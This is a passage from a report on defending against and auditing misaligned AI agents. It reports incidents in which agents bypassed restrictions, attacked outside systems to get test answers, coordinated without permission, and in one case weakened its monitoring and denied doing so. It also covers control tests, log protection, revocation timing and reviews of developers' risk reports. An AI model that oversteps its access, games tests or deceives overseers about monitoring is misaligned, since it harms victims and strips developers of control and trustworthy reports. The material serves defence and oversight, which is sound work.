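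Nobody knows how many incidents there were. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. The article's author counts more than 80 incidents from company reports and other documented cases, and says that about half reached an outside party. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

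The counts can't show which developer has the safest agents, because a company that monitors carefully and publishes what it finds will have more reported cases than one that does neither. The counts are also of little use for estimating how often agents misbehave, because that would require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Persistence or hostility

In most of these cases, the agents seem to have pursued their assigned tasks too hard. The Medicare agent bypassed a restriction while doing its research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to their test. Some agents also had false information about their situation. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on operational failures and faults in its test software. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left its test machines connected to the live internet, although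 the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An agent that attacks a real system because it believes the system is a practice target is not necessarily hostile.

Other details are harder to explain this way. The agent that denied weakening its monitoring was hiding something, whatever its reason for weakening it. OpenAI said its two monitoring cases could be "benign" over-persistence, but also that it had no satisfying explanation. The message board shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission, though they apparently did so to complete the test they had been given.

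The public record is good evidence of over-persistence and weak evidence of lasting hostile goals. It is also biased toward incidents that outsiders may notice, such as a break-in at another company. An agent that quietly spoils a training run may leave nobody with a reason to complain, so the absence of such cases from the developers' disclosures is only mildly reassuring.

For containment, the difference hardly matters, because the developer needs the same network limits, protected logs and shutdown mechanisms against either kind of agent.

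The difference between an over-persistent agent and a hostile one matters more for detection. An over-persistent agent tends to misbehave when something blocks it, which gives the developer a warning sign. If the research agent receives several refusals and then reaches the same file by a new path, the system can pause it and ask an engineer to look. A hostile agent could wait for an easy opportunity and might never trigger a refusal, so monitoring that would have caught every known incident of 2026 might still miss it.

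The two explanations also require different repairs. Clearer instructions about when to stop, and rewards that don't favour getting round restrictions, could reduce over-persistence. If the agent has a goal opposed to the developer's, new instructions won't help much, and the developer may have to abandon that model. It makes sense to assume hostility until the investigation supports a milder explanation, since wrongly assuming it usually wastes only a few days of work.

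### Victims and identity logs

The opinion piece in TechRadar criticises the October practices for addressing only the organisations that train, test or deploy agents, although the victims of the summer's incidents were not running the agents that harmed them. The four layers of monitoring also leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions that an agent uses. An outside company can see which account or token opened its files, even though it can't see the developer's model or harness.

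The first criticism is partly fair. The practices do ask developers to notify victims, share timelines and transcripts with them, and set up channels through which they can report problems. Those channels matter because Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. But the practices don't advise victims on what to do. NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices, but that leaves out companies that are attacked without using any such system.

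The criticism about identity logs seems right, and it also applies within the developer's own organization. When the research agent opens a checkpoint, the clearest evidence is often the identity service's record of which instance received permission. The author's company, Mitiga, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services, but a developer can add identity as a fifth layer with little extra work if each instance already has its own credentials.

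TechRadar suggests practical changes for potential victims: keeping logs for longer than 90 days, making sure developers know whom to contact, and putting notification terms in contracts with suppliers of agents. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on notification. Such terms would not have helped Services Australia if it had no contract with OpenAI, so longer retention is probably the most useful of these measures. An 84-day delay leaves six days of evidence in a 90-day log, and a four-month delay leaves none.

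After an incident, the victim should look for anything the agent left behind, such as new permissions, published software packages or notes for other agents. The developer can't do this alone, because it can revoke only the credentials it controls.

CISA's incident form also lacks a category for AI agents. CISA revised the form in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that it asks whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A victim of the research agent could reasonably choose hacking. The developer might choose insider threat, and an analyst comparing the two reports might not realise that they describe the same event. Until CISA adds a category for agents, both parties should say in their description that an AI agent was the source, and name the model if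 they know it.

### NIST's plan to revise SP 800-61

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that passage in *AI Incident Management* at NIST's workshop in May 2026. At the same workshop, Nelson pointed out that an attack with AI as its victim or target fits the working definition of an incident, and listed other roles separately, such as an AI that deceives people on an attacker's behalf.

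NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, announced in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk quotes the report's warning that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, produce resources for model developers, and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. It may also extend SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence.

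According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants wanted records of a model's reasoning as well as of activity on its machines. They thought ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities could miss changes in a model's behaviour. Together with TechRadar's criticism, this suggests that the logging guide needs to cover both reasoning and identity, because records of one can reveal things that records of the other miss.

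ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an industry group advising NIST on agents gave feedback on the October practices, and that later phases may further address agentic AI.

Guidance for the research agent's developer depends largely on whether NIST publishes Part B of the revised SP 800-61, which would cover unintended actions. If NIST publishes only Part A, on cybersecurity incidents, the main US guide to incident response will give developers detailed advice on handling attacks against their agents, but they will still depend mostly on the voluntary practices when an agent is the attacker.

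## Auditing and certifying a security programme against this threat

A developer that has reworked its controls will want an outsider to confirm that they work, and its customers may want a certificate. How much a certificate proves about the research agent depends on what the developer asked the auditor to check.

### What a certificate or authorisation shows today

To certify a developer under ISO/IEC 27001, an auditor reads the documents, including the scope and the Statement of Applicability, then checks a sample of what staff do in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It shows that the developer runs a working process for the risks it identified within the scope it declared. A developer could certify only the service it sells, which would leave the research agent's cluster outside the certificate.

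NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing mechanisms. For AU-9, which protects logs, an assessor might read the log store's permissions, ask its administrators who can change them, and try to delete a record. The assessor then marks each part of the control "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". In a US agency, a senior official reviews the findings and decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system to operate. These findings depend on which attacker the assessor has in mind. If the assessor tries to delete the record only from an ordinary employee's account, AU-9 may pass even though the research agent's account could have deleted it.

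Neither an ISO/IEC 27001 audit nor an assessment against NIST's high baseline automatically fails an organisation for leaving out a misaligned model, but auditors have some discretion. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a risk assessment method that produces valid results. If a developer publishes reports about the danger of misaligned models but leaves them out of its security risk register, an auditor could reasonably record a nonconformity. NIST's high baseline also includes CA-2(2), which requires the organisation to choose specialised assessments from a list that includes malicious user testing and insider threat assessment. A developer could apply either to its AI agent without any change to NIST's control catalogue.

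### A risk-register entry that an auditor can check

The simplest way to bring the threat into an audit is to write it down in a form that someone can test. A full entry for the research agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The research agent, pursuing a goal its operator did not intend and with no outsider directing it, copies a checkpoint out of the company or changes code or logs so that a training run or safety evaluation gives a false result |
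| Scope | every instance of the agent, the jobs and agents it starts, and the systems that limit or record them |
| Likelihood | assume that the agent will try, and rate only its chance of success |
| Capability | the current capability profile, with its date and the model version |
| Harm | severe for confidentiality and integrity |
| Risk owner | the executive who can suspend the agent over the research team's objections |
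| Treatment | the tailored controls below |
| Remaining risk | subtle sabotage in code that people approved, which the owner accepts in writing |
| Expiry | three months, or earlier if the model, its tools, its access or its chip quota changes |

Each control then needs settings that suit the agent, an owner, evidence that the agent didn't produce, and a pass criterion. The figures here are illustrative.

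| Control and setting | Owner | Evidence | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6: permissions for the current task only | head of identity systems | live permissions, exported by the assessor | no agent holds a permission without an open task, or can change an access rule |
| SC-7(5): connections only to listed services | head of networks | connection attempts from one of the agent's jobs | every unlisted destination is unreachable |
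| AU-9(2): logs copied continuously to a separate system | head of logging | one day's records, compared at both ends | every record arrives within ten seconds, and no agent can alter it |
| AU-5(4): the agent stops if logging fails | head of monitoring | an unannounced test outage | every instance stops within a minute |
| CM-5(4): two people approve each critical change | head of evaluation engineering | approval records and 59 planted harmful edits | every change has two human approvals, and reviewers catch all 59 edits |
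| IR-4: access revoked for all instances together | head of incident response | a timed drill with the agent at work | no system accepts a request more than five minutes after the order |

The test uses 59 planted edits because reviewers who catch only 95% of such edits would catch all 59 about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that they catch more than 95%. A test that allows one miss needs 93 edits for similar confidence. Either result applies only to the kinds of edit that the testers thought to plant.

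The developer should set these criteria before anyone sees a result, as it should for evaluations of the model. Apollo Research recommended that US defence and homeland security agencies write acceptable failure rates into the success metrics of prototype contracts. A company that buys its agent from another developer could write such rates into its own contract.

### Tests that assume the agent is hostile

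An assessor who checks the controls one at a time can miss ways around them in combination, so the assessor should also ask for tests of all the controls working together.

One such test checks whether the boundary holds if the agent is an adversary. A tester working on a replica of the cluster gets the agent's credentials, tools and knowledge of the code, then tries to reach something the agent must never control, such as its own quota. The tester should be at least as skilled as the agent, because a clean result from a weaker tester is little evidence of what the agent could do. Matching the agent's skill may require a capable model from another family working with people.

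For **logs and permissions**, the assessor tests whether the agent can change the logs of its actions or the rules that limit it, including through an edit that a person approves. The assessor should compare the receiving systems' logs with the tester's own notes. If the tester made 40 attempts and the logs contain 37, the control has failed, even if none of the attempts succeeded.

**Revocation time** is the time from the order to stop until the last system refuses the agent's requests. An administrator may disable an account in seconds, but a storage service that caches permissions for ten minutes will go on accepting requests until the cache expires. The acceptable time depends on how much the agent could take before then. If all copies of the agent share a download limit of 10 megabytes a second, they can download 3 gigabytes in five minutes, which is 0.3% of a one-terabyte checkpoint,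 or about 5% of one compressed to a sixteenth of that size.

The assessor can also check the tests by secretly weakening one control on the replica. If the testers still report that every control works, their earlier clean results deserve much less trust.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also write their own arguments that misalignment risk is low, and outsiders have started to review those arguments. The reviews show how an assessment works when the assessor does consider a misaligned model, though they aren't security certifications.

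Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

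Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

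The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

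An assessor can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. Suppose the assessor is already 90% sure that the risk is low, and the developer's method returns "low" 95% of the time when that is true. If the method would also return "low" 60% of the time when the risk was high, a "low" result raises the assessor's confidence only to about 93%. If it would make that mistake only 5% of the time, confidence rises to more than 99%. An auditor should therefore ask how often a method would miss the problem, as well as what it found.

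Incomplete evidence is another problem. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and identified a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

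The wider search is reassuring, but the mistake was found only because someone outside had asked for records. An assessor of the research agent should first check that the log collection is complete, for example by comparing it with the scheduler's list of jobs, because even a perfect sample proves very little if the collection is incomplete. Because Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, people or another developer's model should also recheck a sample.

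METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI accelerated it. Anthropic had concluded that its models had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before.

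Giving reviewers access doesn't let the public see the same evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that heavy redactions to METR's related report on the speed of development make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy, which makes it far less independent than a bank examiner. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, which would help METR gather evidence but would still depend on company policy.

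### When a low-risk verdict expires

A finding that risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage holds only until a more capable model replaces that model, whereas a finding based on working controls can hold for as long as they work.

A model may soon gain abilities that an audit found it lacked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold over the three years of an ISO certificate. The trend isn't a reliable guide over that long a period, and completing longer tasks doesn't mean a model can evade monitoring. But annual audits are clearly too infrequent for a verdict that depends on what the model can't do.

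The developer may not notice when the verdict no longer holds, because tests lose their value once models pass them all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research had already reached that point. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

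According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the risk from two Claude models "very low" and argued that the rating would also hold for future models within a stated scope. As a partial remedy, a certificate for the research agent could similarly state the capability limit it relies on, such as "no model behind the agent has completed the hardened test network", and lapse when a model exceeds it. That example limit would already have been useless by December 2026.

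Reviews timed to product releases also miss the period when developers use models internally before release. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model in August. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead piloted a one-month assessment of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its June progress report, METR (2026) called such periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than reviews of a single model at its release. They also suit the research agent better, since the developer might never release it.

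### What three state laws require

American states have begun to require some of this from the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
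| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | start of 2027 | similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law comes closest to requiring developers to consider a misaligned model. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer that never considered its own model as a threat would struggle to write a compliant framework. Critical safety incidents under the law also include some cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring.

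The duty is narrower than a security team needs, however. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A copied checkpoint or a falsified evaluation could be disastrous for the developer without meeting that threshold. The law also requires only a description of the developer's approach, not specific controls such as separate logs or a revocation time. New York's lawmakers drew heavily on California's text when they amended the RAISE Act, so a similar reading probably applies there.

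The Illinois audits could add the most, depending on what auditors compare the developer with. If they mainly check whether it follows its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. That is a reasonable aim when the technology changes this quickly, but auditors can't find a breach of a commitment the framework doesn't contain.

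### An overlay, a revised SL5 standard or a separate standard

None of this gives auditors a shared list of what to check. There are three obvious ways to write one.

**An overlay for agents** would be the easiest to adopt. Thiergart and colleagues chose the overlay format for their SL5 draft because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and can see what is new. An overlay can also fill in values that SP 800-53 leaves open, so that "promptly" becomes five minutes and every assessor applies the same test. The overlay that NIST plans for groups of agents could cover shared limits and simultaneous revocation. However, private companies don't have to use an overlay, and NIST's may focus on defending agents rather than defending against them.

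**A revised SL5 standard** would build on a draft that already lists a misaligned model as an adversary. The draft also acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who know which controls are workable on their clusters. But if the new controls apply only to companies building for SL5, most developers with a research agent will ignore them for years. The task force could avoid this by publishing the agent controls separately, for use at any security level.

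**A separate standard** could require organisations to treat a misaligned model as an adversary. It could also combine tests of the controls with evidence about the model's behaviour, for which SP 800-53 has no control family, and set the conditions under which a certificate lapses. But a new standard would take years to write, and auditors would have to be trained to use it. Being separate also wouldn't be enough to ensure that organisations consider this threat, since ISO/IEC 42001, an existing certifiable standard for managing AI, still leaves them to identify their own risks.

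The overlay seems the best starting point. NIST and the SL5 Task Force could share controls, with stricter values for the higher level. A separate standard would be more useful for deciding how much evidence about a model's behaviour is enough, which overlays handle badly. An overlay from NIST could also acquire some legal weight without a new law, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. A developer that ignored the overlay would have to explain why.
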